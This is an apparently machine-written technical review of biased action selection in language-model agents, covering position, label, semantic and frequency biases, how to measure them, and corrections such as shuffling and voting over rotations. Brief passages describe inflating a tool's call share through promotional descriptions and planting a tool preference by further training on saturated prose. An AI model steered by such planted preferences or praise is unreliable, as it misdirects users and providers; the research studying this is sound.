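# Correcting biased action selection in language-model agents: prompt changes, option reordering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

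## Biased choices in agents and where they can be corrected

A language-model agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and receiving their results. An action can be anything a program can carry out, such as a call to a software tool, a purchase or a move in a game. Action selection is biased when features irrelevant to the goal, such as the order of the options, systematically shift the agent's choices. This happens often, and the remedies range from shuffling the options to retraining the model.

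A user asks an agent, "What is the weather in Paris?", and the agent can call any of five weather services to answer. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on this choice and nine others like it, each with five tools that do the same job. At every step the model receives a prompt containing the instructions, the names and descriptions of the five tools, the user's question and, in a longer task, a record of earlier calls and their results. The model writes a reply, and the surrounding program carries out the action by calling the tool named in the reply.

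An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it sees to what it does. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) stresses that a language-model agent's policy takes in text and puts out text. Any detail of wording can therefore change the action, including details that a conventional decision program never receives. The task objective is the measurable goal used to judge whether one call is better than another, here perhaps the share of questions that end in an accurate forecast.

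### The biases

Position bias is the tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools with identical listings, and the first tool's share of the calls was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. The direction of the bias can differ between models. In an exploratory run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option in only 21% of trials. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that choices shift towards the front of the list as it grows. Search agents are also sensitive to order. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), swapping the order of a page that supports a wrong answer and a page that supports the right one had a detectable effect of 7.6 to 66 points in nine models.

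Large models now do much better on exam questions with one right answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put the right answer in each of the four positions and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. Averaged over four styles of English prompt, the gap was 20.7 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2's gap reached 20.8 points in Chinese. These figures are compatible with the 72-point gap that Wang measured in GPT-5.4-nano, because that gap fell to zero when one of the two tools did not cover the region or language the request needed. Position seems to work largely as a tie-breaker in Wang's test, so an agent could do well on the exam and still send most of its weather questions to whichever service is listed first.

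Label bias is favouring an option because of the symbol attached to it, such as "A" or "1". In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) spread the correct answers evenly over four letters and found that llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Since A normally comes first, this could have been position bias, so they shuffled the letters in one test, letting A label any position, and removed them in another. In GPT-3.5-turbo, shuffling the letters barely changed the imbalance, while removing them eliminated most of it, which suggests label bias rather than position bias. Those models are old, and the cause may differ for longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* ran a control with reversed index numbers and attributes the drift it found toward the front of the list mainly to order.

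A semantic prior is a model's expectation of an option's value based on the option's name or description. Austin and colleagues measured the effect of semantic priors with a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it has to discover. In one version, the options were fields to farm. When the best field was named "Productive Grassland" and the worst "Arid Desert", OLMo-3.1-32B lost 1% of the reward it could have lost. When the two names were swapped, it lost 97%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 15% with either naming in the farming version, but when the task was recommending clothes, misleading names raised its loss from 7% to 56%.

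Unlike the other biases, semantic priors often help, because names usually carry information. They become a problem when the person writing a tool's description has an interest in promoting it. Wang added uncheckable praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", and four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the calls by about 43 percentage points.

Frequency bias is the tendency to repeat the action that occurs most often in the context, regardless of the reward it brought. A weather agent with this bias, whose log shows forty calls to one service, will call that service again even if its forecasts were poor. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, filled the histories of ten-option bandits with up to 100 repetitions of a single action. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter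 version chose it 14% of the time.

The larger model had a different fault, greediness, which means settling on the best option tried so far while others remain untried. For example, a greedy agent that gets decent forecasts from two services never finds out that a third is better. Over 50 steps, the larger Gemma2 models tried an average of 65% of the options when there were ten, and only 45% when there were twenty. Schmied and colleagues also describe a knowing–doing gap, in which the model works out the right action and then takes another. In their tests, 87% of the written reasoning was correct, yet 64% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy. These are older models of small to medium size, so the percentages are weak evidence about current frontier agents.

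### Where the biases come from

Biased choices in agents arise partly from the architecture of the underlying model. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traced position bias to two components of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Causal attention lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw only on the tokens before it, and positional encoding marks each token's position. The transformer's other operations give the same result wherever a passage appears. In the paper's experiments, causal attention generally favoured distant text, and the most popular positional encoding favoured nearby text.

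*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a simplified network made only of attention layers is biased towards early tokens. An early token influences later ones both directly and through every token in between, so its influence accumulates from layer to layer. In the limit of many layers, the first token supplies the whole context. Position encodings that weaken attention with distance work against this bias. Because the two effects compete, a developer cannot use the theory to predict which position a given model will favour.

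The associations come from pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Blankenstein and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of prose saturated with mentions of one language-identification tool. The tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, nearly all of it in the first third of training. Exposure can therefore create a preference, though the tool never came close to dominating its group. Schmied and colleagues suspect that frequency bias also comes from pretraining, since programs that learn by imitation similarly tend to copy past actions.

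The best-controlled evidence on where bias comes from concerns cognitive biases, the departures from rational judgement that psychologists study in people, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination, and scored every model on 32 biases. The scores grouped by pretraining far more clearly than by instruction data, and versions of Llama-2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other developers showed the same pattern. The controlled part covered only two base models and the study did not test tool choice, so the evidence is only suggestive for agents.

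Later work attributes a larger role in bias to post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked successive versions of Olmo-3-7B for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly. The share of questions on which one answer dominated rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% after the last stage. Preferences that persisted when the scenario changed rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, so most of the preferences added by post-training depended on the wording.

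Studies disagree about whether pretrained models follow misleading hints, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that they almost never do, and that alignment tuning amplifies the internal signal three- to fivefold. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that most pretrained models do follow hints in plain text. In chat format, these models seldom answer correctly even without a hint, so there are few right answers for a hint to overturn, which may explain part of the disagreement. Training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples was enough to bring out the behaviour in chat format, and the final reinforcement-learning stage strengthened it in 12 of 13 comparisons. A developer who trains an agent for an unrelated purpose may well change its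 biases too.

### What a corrected choice would be

Correcting a bias requires some idea of what the agent should do instead, which depends on the options. When one tool is better for the task, the agent should choose it, and spreading calls evenly would be a failure. In Wang's file-management trials, the request involved a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB while the other accepted up to 2 GB. GPT-5.4-nano picked the 5 MB tool in half of the trials when that tool's description contained no praise, and in 80% when it did. An agent that picks the same tool regardless of the order in which the tools are listed still fails if that tool cannot do the job.

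Where the tools are equivalent, as the five weather services are by construction, the user loses nothing whichever one the agent calls. The providers may lose a good deal, since many charge per request and Blankenstein and colleagues found that some tools received up to ten times as many calls as others with the same function. Their target is for each of the five services to receive a fifth of the calls. This is a standard of fairness between providers, which an agent's owner might reasonably not share. Removing position bias is not enough to meet it, because an agent that calls the same provider however the tools are ordered has no position bias but still uses the five services as unevenly as possible.

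An agent meant to imitate people, such as a stand-in for human subjects in a simulated market, may need a bias that should be corrected in other agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and language models choosing from randomly ordered lists, and the people showed the stronger position bias. Making those models even less sensitive to order would make them worse imitations. An agent with a task objective should choose the best option even if people share its bias. When its tools are interchangeable, it should use them evenly if the owner wants that.

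### Where a correction can enter

The least intrusive place to correct a biased choice is the option list. A developer can shuffle the five weather services before each call, or drop those that cannot answer the question. The next least intrusive place is the wording. The developer can replace promotional names with neutral ones, rewrite the task description, or instruct the model to ignore the order of the options. The developer can also let the model reason more before it chooses an action.

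A larger intervention changes the program around the model. The program might ask the same question several times with the list in different orders and combine the answers, or ask the model only which services could do the job and then choose among those at random. All of these are prompt-level corrections in a broad sense, since they change the model's input or how the program uses its replies, but not its weights, the learned numbers inside the network. Wang and colleagues' remedy falls just outside this group because it changes the attention computation at run time so that the order of passages has no effect. This needs no training but does need access to the model's internals.

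The most intrusive point is the weights themselves. A training-time correction alters them so that the unmodified prompt produces a better choice.

### The training methods in plain terms

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on examples of the desired output. For the weather agent, a developer would collect prompts, pair each with the call the agent should make, and adjust the weights to make those calls more probable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that the result of this imitation depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and that errors can compound once the agent reaches situations the demonstrations did not cover.

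Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning uses a score for the model's output, so it needs no example answers. In the set-up of Schmied and colleagues, the prompt holds the instructions and the recent history of actions and rewards. The model writes a short passage of reasoning that ends in an action, and the program extracts the action and carries it out. The environment then returns a reward, with five points deducted if the text contained no valid action. Training makes the reasoning and actions that earned more reward more probable. To keep the process stable, it limits how far one update can shift the probabilities and penalizes drift away from the original model.

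A reward of 0.6 may be good for one prompt and poor for another, so older methods train a second network to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards, so an accurate forecast counts for more when most of the other attempts failed. But if a strongly biased agent calls the first service in every attempt and earns the same reward each time, the comparison does not push the model towards trying another service.

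Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources for either kind of training. The developer freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, whose output is added to that of the frozen layers. Each adapter is low-rank, meaning that it is the product of two thin matrices, and so has far fewer numbers to learn than the full matrix it modifies. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA for their controlled experiments and required the adapted models to reach at least 85% of the gain in general-knowledge accuracy that full fine-tuning had brought. Blankenstein and colleagues also used adapters to plant a tool preference in Qwen3-8B, so LoRA can shift an agent's choices, at least toward a bias.

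## Measuring the bias and its cost to the task

A developer who suspects a bias has to measure how much irrelevant features change the agent's choices, and how much worse the agent performs the task as a result. A large bias does not always make performance much worse, because the options may be equally good.

### Isolating the effect of order

The test repeats one decision with the same request, tools and history of earlier calls. The developer changes only the order of the tools and records which one the agent calls. Each description moves with its tool, and the developer counts choices by tool, so an agent that calls the same tool in a new position counts as unchanged. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) used this design on recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the original order, the reverse and six random orders for each question. Every request was separate,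 so no earlier answer could influence a later one.

Five tools can be listed in 120 orders. Cyclic rotation, which shifts the list one step at a time, uses only five of them and puts every tool in every position once. However, rotation keeps most neighbours together, so it can miss an effect that depends on which tools are adjacent. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) also used the rotations of the reversed list. Longer lists need more orders. For a question with 12 options, *Maya a1* (2026) replaced six orders with 24 random ones because six gave too few observations per position.

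A model may also change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, because most systems sample their output at random. Repeating the identical prompt shows how often this happens. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical requests to JEV, a model built to return decisions directly, and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the two options changed the winner in about 9% of pairs, far more than noise would explain. Ordinary language models can be noisier. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), models from 2026 that judged pairs of answers repeated 91 to 98% of their verdicts on identical input. If a judge repeats only 91% of its verdicts, a 9% change after a swap is no evidence of position bias.

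The answers to one question under five orders are correlated, because an easy question is easy in every order. Khan and colleagues therefore computed their intervals by resampling questions 1,000 times, keeping each question's answers together.

### Separating order from labels

Rotating the list of tools cannot separate position bias from label bias if "A" always marks the first tool. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through four positions and found that some models avoided option D. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the test could not show whether the models avoided the letter D or the last position.

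Rotating the order and the labels independently separates their effects. With five tools, this requires 25 prompts, in which each tool appears once with every combination of position and label. Averaging over the labels gives the effect of position, and averaging over the positions gives the effect of the label.

A simpler test removes the labels and measures the remaining bias, but label and position biases can offset each other. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, the bias of two Llama-2 models rose slightly on two of three benchmarks, which suggests that the two biases had been partly canceling out. The dominant bias also varies. Zheng and colleagues found mostly label bias in GPT-3.5-turbo. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of legal exam questions without the questions, and found that position mattered more than the letter.

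Tool names are a harder case because they have meaning. Replacing them with neutral codes removes both the semantic prior and any preference for the name itself. To measure the prior, a developer therefore has to swap the names between tools, as Austin and colleagues did with their fields.

### Measures of bias

Total variation distance measures how far a set of choices is from an even split. If the agent gives option i a share Pᵢ of its choices among n options, the distance is

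D = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/n|

The total variation distance from an even split is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. Suppose five weather services, always listed in the same order, receive shares of 0.46, 0.20, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10. The differences from 0.20 are 0.26, 0, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.10, which sum to 0.52. The distance is half that sum, or 0.26. The maximum for five options is 0.8, when one of them receives every call.

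A developer who rotates the list can compute the distance over services or over positions. An agent that always calls the same service scores 0.8 over services and 0 over positions, and one that always calls the first service listed scores the reverse.

Even an unbiased agent will rarely produce an exactly even split. With 50 independent choices among five options, chance alone gives an average distance of about 0.11, and with 1,000 choices about 0.025. In very large samples, even trivial biases become statistically significant. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) collected 29,580 answers from a Claude model to questions with five options in random order. The positions received between 18.8% and 22.1% of the answers. This departure from an even split was highly significant, but the distance was only 0.02. A developer should therefore report the size of the bias with an interval,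 not just a p-value.

Consistency is the share of requests on which the agent picks the same option under every order. Consistent accuracy is the share on which it picks the best option under every order. For N requests:

consistency = (requests with one choice under all orders) / N

consistent accuracy = (requests with the best choice under all orders) / N

Some studies instead measure how often two option orders give different answers, which makes the bias look smaller. For Qwen3-1.7B, Khan and colleagues found that two orders gave different answers 28% of the time, but the answers to 55% of questions changed under at least one of eight orders.

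Accuracy can fail to show that the order of the options affects a model's answers. In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026), randomizing the order changed accuracy by less than one point. But on questions whose options formed a scale, two random orders produced the same answer only 58 to 78% of the time. Some answers became right and others became wrong, so the changes largely cancelled out.

Agents that choose repeatedly need measures that cover the whole run. Action coverage is the number of different options tried so far divided by n. Regret is the reward lost by not having chosen the best option throughout:

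regret after T steps = Σ (v_best − v_chosen), summed over the T steps

Here v is an option's average reward. Low coverage suggests greediness, but only regret shows whether it did any harm. An agent that finds the best of ten services on its first call and never tries another has 10% coverage and no regret.

### What the bias costs

For a single choice, the expected loss is

L = Σ Pᵢ (v_best − vᵢ)

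where vᵢ is now the share of calls to service i that succeed. If all five services succeed equally often, every term is zero and so is the loss. If the favoured service succeeds 80% of the time and the others 90%, the loss is 0.46 × 0.10 = 0.046, or 46 extra failures per 1,000 calls.

The bias causes only part of that loss, because an agent that spread its calls evenly would still send a fifth of them to the worse service. The table compares the two agents. The biased agent's distance from an even split is 0.26 in every row.

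| Favoured service succeeds | Other four succeed | Loss with the bias | Loss with even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.054 | 0.080 |

In the second row, evening out the calls recovers 0.026 of the loss, and the agent can recover the rest only by learning to avoid the bad service. In the last row, the bias happens to favour the best service, so evening out the calls would make the agent worse.

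The extra loss compared with even choice is at most D × (v_best − v_worst). A developer can use this bound to decide quickly whether a bias matters. If the best and worst services differ by one percentage point in success rate, a distance of D = 0.26 causes at most 2.6 extra failures per 1,000 calls.

The developer has to measure the success rates by calling each service on the same requests. These rates often depend on the request; for example, one service may cover Paris and another Nairobi. In that case, the developer should compute the loss for each request and then average the losses, since an agent may call one service 46% of the time simply because it is the right one for 46% of the requests.

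### Flip rate and positional skew

An uneven spread over positions can arise in different ways. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separated how often the order changes an answer from which positions the changed answers fall in. The flip rate F is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes across the rotations, so it equals one minus consistency.

A question with a stable answer cannot make the positions uneven, because its chosen option visits each position exactly once. Only the questions that flip can do so. If g_r is the share of their answers that falls on position r, the share of all answers at that position is

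f_r = (1 − F)/n + F · g_r

Subtracting 1/n from both sides gives f_r − 1/n = F · (g_r − 1/n). The standard deviation of the shares over the positions is therefore the flip rate times the standard deviation of g, which Ok and colleagues call the positional skew. Total variation distance scales with the flip rate in the same way, so a distance of 0.26 over positions could come from an agent that flips on every request and mildly favours the early positions, or from one that flips on about a third of requests and always takes the first tool on those.

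The two parts vary separately in practice. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the options changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one set of questions and 8.5% in another, but the model leaned towards the second option in the first set and had almost no lean in the other.

A correction can reduce one part of the bias without much effect on the other. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. Dividing out each model's general preference for particular letters lowered the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining each order with its reverse lowered mainly the flip rate. On questions with at least three options, this combination also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions answered wrongly under every order rose by 6.2 points. Some of the gain in consistency therefore came from models settling on a wrong answer, so consistency needs to be read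 alongside accuracy.

### When position bias appears

Position bias is strongest when the options are close in value. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) describes a simple model in which each option has a score and the option in the favoured position gets a fixed bonus. The order then decides the choice only when the scores differ by less than the bonus.

The evidence fits this model fairly well. Ok and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two leading options and found that, about 85% of the time, the gap was smaller for a question whose answer flipped than for one whose answer stayed the same. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that position bias in models judging speech recordings grew as the recordings became closer in quality.

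Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the extreme case of identical options. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and to reply with one letter. Their reflexivity index is

R = 1 − |P_A − P_B| / (P_A + P_B)

The score equals 1 if the model splits its choices evenly between identical portfolios and 0 if it always picks the same letter. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.836. Favoring one letter costs the investor nothing here, since both letters lead to the same portfolio.

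When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models favoured it after Buchanan and Foster averaged the results for each menu and its mirror image to cancel the position bonus. This shows that the models can identify the better portfolio, but not that each would pick it in both menu orders. The models also answered without reasoning first, so an agent that reasons before acting may behave differently.

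Results for newer models are mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it used as judges. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models which of two attributes an AI system should improve. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma 4 31B were almost unaffected by the order, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice nearly half the time. The scores are probably closer together in this task because choosing between two desirable attributes has no right answer. The size of the position bonus evidently also differs between models.

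Position bias can hurt task performance even when it decides only between options the model scores almost equally, because those scores are the model's own estimates and can be wrong. In Wang's trials, for example, GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool that could not accept the file.

The difficulty of a test also affects whether bias can be detected. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four commercial models on five subjects of MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, with the answers in every order, using 24,000 calls. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Frontier models score above that range on MMLU, so Tamba interprets the lack of detectable bias there as "not measurable" rather than as evidence that the models are unbiased.

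The flip rate has an upper limit of n × (1 − accuracy), where n is the number of options, because every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer. With four options and 98% accuracy, at most 8% of questions can flip. The lower limit looks less general. Khan and colleagues compressed Qwen3-0.6B to four bits per weight, which cut its accuracy to 35%, and its choices were 0.53 away from an even split over positions. The best requests for testing an agent are those that several tools can handle equally well, because the agent's choice can then vary widely even when its success rate is high.

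### Finding the bias within an agent's run

An agent that searches for information reads a page of results, opens some of them and then answers, and a bias can enter at any of these steps. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* investigates where it does. The two researchers generated 1,000 fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents each, so that the agents could not answer from memory. They gave the agents one tool for searching and another for opening a document, and logged what the search returned, what the agent opened and what it answered.

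The anchoring test measured how sensitive the models were to the first search result. The first page of results always held one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the wrong-answer and right-answer documents changed. The effect is the increase in wrong answers when the misleading document came first. In a passive control, the models had no tools and received five evidence documents in full, and the document that came first again varied.

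The sunk-cost test measured persistence with a failing approach. The researchers filled the agent's history with either ten steps along a dead end or ten neutral steps of similar length. The effect is how much lower the share of runs that switched to a productive line of search was after the dead-end steps than after the neutral ones. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Anchoring during search | Anchoring with all evidence in the prompt | Sunk cost |
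|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

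Claude Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its anchoring effect is uncertain.

The zeros in the passive control are stronger evidence than a failure to find an effect. The researchers had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if its whole 90% interval lay within five points of zero. Nine of the ten models met that standard. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Sol by pasting all the evidence into one prompt would have missed an effect of 45 points.

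The gap between the two anchoring columns cannot be attributed to searching alone, because the passive models received full texts, while the searching agents had three tool calls and could not read everything. Some models also avoided wrong answers by refusing to choose. GLM-5, for example, refused in 140 of the 200 passive trials where the misleading document came first.

Models seem to go wrong at different steps. With the misleading result first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong answer in those runs, but did so in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. Opus 5 seems to need help choosing which documents to open, while Sol seems to need help weighing what it has read. This comparison is only suggestive, because the agents chose which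 documents to open. The test for the knowing–doing gap compares an agent's reasoning with its next action, to check for a fault one step later.

In the sunk-cost test, the neutral history affected only Qwen3-Next, so a long history was not the main problem. Qwen3-Next switched in every run with no history, in 87% with the neutral history and in 23.5% with the dead end. Describing the earlier work as someone else's had no detectable effect on any model. Sunk cost in people is usually explained by commitment to their own past decisions, so the agents' persistence may be closer to copying the context.

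### What a fitted learning model adds

Repeated choices can turn a slight initial preference into a fixed habit. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between Planet X and Planet Y 100 times per run, with 200 runs per setting. In one version, each planet yielded gold 25% of the time. The models nearly always started with X. At temperature zero, the least random setting, 90 to 97% of runs gave one planet at least 80% of the visits. Despite this extreme bias, the models found gold about 25 times per run, the average for any strategy, so their expected regret was zero.

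In the other version, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, so always choosing X would earn 75 rewards on average. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1 earned 73.2 rewards and Gemini 2.5 earned 74.2, so their regret was about two rewards and one reward, respectively. These figures probably make the models look better than they are, because the better planet was also the one they preferred at the start. A fairer test would make Y the better planet in half of the runs.

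To explain the behaviour, the researchers fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of learning from reward. After each visit, the value V of the chosen planet moves towards the reward r:

V_new = V + A · (r − V)

The learning rate A sets how far it moves. The probability of choosing Y is then

P(Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ · (V_Y − V_X)))

where a higher τ, the inverse temperature, means that the agent picks the higher-valued planet more reliably. The fitted learning rates were low, at 0.09 to 0.22 with equal payoffs and 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. The fitted τ was almost exactly 5, the maximum the researchers allowed, in every setting but one. On this account the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so an early win locks in a preference that later losses barely weaken. Raising the sampling temperature mostly left this pattern in place.

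The fitted model understates how rigidly the language models behaved. If a win counts as 1, then with τ at 5 it predicts that a planet valued at 0.25 would be chosen over an untried one at 0 only 78% of the time. But at temperature zero with equal payoffs, the language models abandoned a planet after just 3 to 9% of losses. The fitted model may be missing a tendency to repeat the last action whatever it earned, which is close to frequency bias. Wang and colleagues name a term for this as a possible extension. Adding it would help a developer tell whether an agent needs to explore more or to stop copying its own history.

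## Reordering, averaging and filtering the options

The simplest correction for position bias is to shuffle the options before each call. This takes one line of code and no extra calls, although it stops the provider from reusing cached work on the tool list. Shuffling gives every option the same chance of appearing in each position, but it does not necessarily make the agent choose better.

Suppose an agent chooses among five weather services, one of which is best for each request. With probability 0.4 the agent lapses and takes the first service on the list. Otherwise it picks the best one. When the best service is listed first, the agent always calls it, because even a lapse lands on the right service. When the best service is anywhere else, the agent calls it 60% of the time. A random order puts the best service first a fifth of the time, so the agent calls it with probability

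0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

The other 32% of calls go to inferior services. A fixed order also gives 68% on average if the best service is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so shuffling doesn't reduce the average number of errors for the agent's owner. It does spread them more evenly across services and users. Under a fixed order, the service at the top receives every mistaken call, and a user whose requests all need the third service gets the best one only 60% of the time. Shuffling gives every service a turn at the top and every user 68%, which is fairer to the providers and removes any reason to pay for the top place.

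### Choosing the order deliberately

A developer with some idea of which service is best can list that one first. If the guess is right with probability g, the agent calls the best service with probability 0.6 + 0.4g. A guess that is right half the time gives 80%, and any guess better than one in five beats a random order. But when the agent lapses, it now always picks the developer's guess, so it is a weaker check on that guess.

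Different models also favour different positions. Zheng and colleagues moved all the right answers in an exam to the same position and compared the scores. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the right answer was always at A and 41.2% when it was always at D. An instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B did the reverse, scoring 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest at C. A developer who lists the likely best tool first without measuring the agent's bias may therefore put it where the agent is least likely to choose it.

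A developer without a guess can still rotate the options on a schedule instead of ordering them randomly, but the choice seems to matter little. When Blankenstein and colleagues compared the two methods in GPT-3.5-turbo, no tool's share of the calls differed by more than about ten percentage points.

### Shuffling when choices build on each other

Shuffling is less effective when early choices determine what the agent learns. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents play the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test in which a player repeatedly draws cards from four lettered decks. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run, and the other two pay $50 and make money. The models, which included GPT-oss-20b and three smaller ones, strongly preferred certain letters on the first draw, so the researchers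 varied which two letters marked the profitable decks from game to game, covering all six possible pairs.

Shuffling reduced the order bias but did not remove it. On average, the agents learned to favour a good deck. But when deck A was not one of the good ones, they often moved to deck B, a losing deck whose penalties are rare. Part of this shift may come from a preference for rare losses, so the remaining skew is not a reliable measure of order bias.

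The order stayed fixed within each game, which probably explains much of the remainder. A model biased toward the letter A opens with A in every game, so it first learns about whichever deck has that label. The good and bad starts balance out in the researchers' averages over many games, but within a single game the agent must continue from the start it got. A developer could also shuffle the order during a run, as long as each option keeps its name. If A meant one deck in round 3 and another in round 4, the agent's record of past rewards would be useless.

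### Voting over rotations

The program can also ask the agent for the same decision several times. It shows the agent all five rotations of the list, collects one proposed call for each, and carries out only the most common one.

In the weather example, each service comes first in one rotation. The best service gets a vote in the rotation where it comes first, whether or not the agent lapses. In each of the other four rotations it gets a vote unless the agent lapses, and each lapse gives a single vote to a different rival. No rival can get more than one vote, so the best service wins outright unless the agent lapses in all four. If lapses are independent between calls, that happens with probability 0.4⁴ = 0.0256. All five services then have one vote each, and a random tie-break picks the best one a fifth of the time:

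1 − 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁴/5 ≈ 0.98

Voting does not help if lapses depend on the request instead of occurring independently on each call. Suppose the agent lapses under every rotation for 40% of requests, perhaps because it cannot tell the services apart, and never lapses for the rest. Each of the difficult requests then ends in a five-way tie. The vote picks the best service 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 68% of the time, the same as a single call with the services in random order.

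| Method | Calls per decision | Lapses independent | Same decisions always lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, best service first | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed order, best service elsewhere | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Random order | 1 | 68% | 68% |
| Vote over five rotations | 5 | 98% | 68% |

Real agents fall in between. If half of the requests have a lapse probability of 0.8 and the other half have none, the average is still 0.4, and the vote gives 84%. The evidence suggests that lapses cluster. Khan and colleagues sorted questions by the gap between the model's two leading options. Qwen3-0.6B gave different answers under two orders 72% of the time for the questions with the smallest gaps, and almost never for those with the largest. Some of this is built into the comparison, since the gap and the flips come from the same answers. Still, a vote is clearly least reliable on the requests where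 the model lapses most often.

A developer who sees a tie between five different proposals knows that the order decided each of them, and can send the request to a stronger model or apply a fixed rule. Khan and colleagues tested whether agreement between four orders indicates that an answer is correct. A randomly picked correct answer had more agreement than a randomly picked wrong one about 70% of the time in Qwen3-0.6B and 80% in Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 50% by chance.

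Changing the order is also a better use of extra calls than repeating the same prompt. In the example with independent lapses, five calls in one fixed order would pick the best service only about 75% of the time on average, because every lapse adds a vote for the same rival. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews an older test of language models that judged pairs of answers. The test compared repeated sampling in one order with repeated sampling in swapped orders, at equal cost. Swapping gave slightly higher agreement with human verdicts, raising it from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT.

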